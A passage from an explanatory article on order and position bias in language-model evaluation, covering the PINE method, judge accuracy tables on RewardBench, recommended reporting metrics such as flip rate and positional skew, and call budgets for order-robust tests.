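1. Each document can draw on all the others, including those after it. Within a document, tokens still draw only on earlier ones, so the order of the words still counts.
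2. The model ignores the documents' original positions. When it processes one document, it treats that document as the last and arranges the others by how much attention it pays them, with the most relevant one closest. The text after the documents, including the model's own answer, ranks them in the same way.

The model calculates this attention without position codes, so the process does not depend on the order of the documents. The same method works when a judge compares two candidate answers.

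Wang and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. For reasoning problems, they report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases, compared with judges that saw each pair in a random order. A random order should score about the average of the two fixed orders, but for several models it scored much less:

| Judge | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
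|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

PINE removes the order effect in every case, but its accuracy gains are less reliable than they appear in the comparison with random order. Measured against the average of the two fixed orders, the gain shrinks from 8.1 points to 0.2 for Llama-3-8B and from 8.7 to 3.5 for Llama-3-70B.

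For questions about retrieved documents, PINE scored 1.2 points above ordinary processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. For judges, it took about twice as long as ordinary processing, which is no faster than asking in both orders. For 20 documents, it took about eight times as long, which is still less time than the 20 calls of a rotation set. PINE requires access to the model's internal calculations, and it suits only inputs whose order carries no information, so it would be wrong for the messages in a conversation.

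### What to report

Ok and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate and the positional skew together with accuracy. Hanna and Feng recommend accuracy, the flip rate and RStd. Accuracy at each position provides the worst position as well as RStd, so one table can satisfy both. These are invented results for two models, each tested in four rotations:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.0% | 79.5% |
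| Flip rate | 18% | 9% |
| Two calls disagree, same order | 3% | 3% |
| Two calls disagree, different orders | 11% | 5% |
| Positional skew | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy with correct answers at A | 85.5% | 80.2% |
| At B | 83.0% | 78.6% |
| At C | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| At D | 77.5% | 79.9% |

Model P leads by 2.5 points on average, but its accuracy varies by 8 points with the position of the correct answer, and it trails by 2.4 points when that answer is at D. The order effect is larger than the gap between the models, and anyone who ranks P first should report this. They should also give both models' accuracy in each rotation, so readers can see whether P leads in all of them.

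The report also needs a description of the test:

- which changes the evaluator made, whether labels moved with the options, and which items they left out, such as questions with "all of the above"
- which orders they used, and how often they repeated each one
- the confidence intervals, calculated from whole questions
- any correction, with the scores before and after it, the share of questions that became stable but wrong, and whether the deployed system will use it

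A majority vote over a fixed set of orders has a flip rate of zero by construction, so only the flip rate measured before the vote is informative.

For an exam of 1,000 questions with four options, a cheap version needs twice as many calls as an ordinary test, and a full version 16 times as many:

| Calls per model | Cheap | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Every question in the original order | 1,000 | 1,000 |
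| The other three rotations | 600, for 200 random questions | 3,000 |
| Repeats | 400, two orders once more for the same 200 | 8,000, all four rotations twice more |
| The reverse of each rotation | None | 4,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 16,000 |

The reversed orders reveal some flips that rotations miss, and they are needed to compute the reversal product. The reduced version can detect a large effect but can't rule out a modest one. With 200 questions, a flip rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the accuracy at each letter is even less certain. If the reduced version shows an effect close in size to the gap between two models, the evaluator should run the full version before ranking them.

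The same approach works for other tests. In the cheap versions below, the evaluator repeats every condition once for 100 of the items, and in the full versions they run everything three times:

| Test | Cheap | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, 500 pairs | Both orders: 1,200 calls | Both orders: 3,000 calls |
| Long prompt, 500 questions | Start, middle and end: 1,800 calls | Five positions: 7,500 calls |
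| Left–right questions, 400 images | Four cells: 2,000 calls | Eight cells, with the options also swapped: 9,600 calls |
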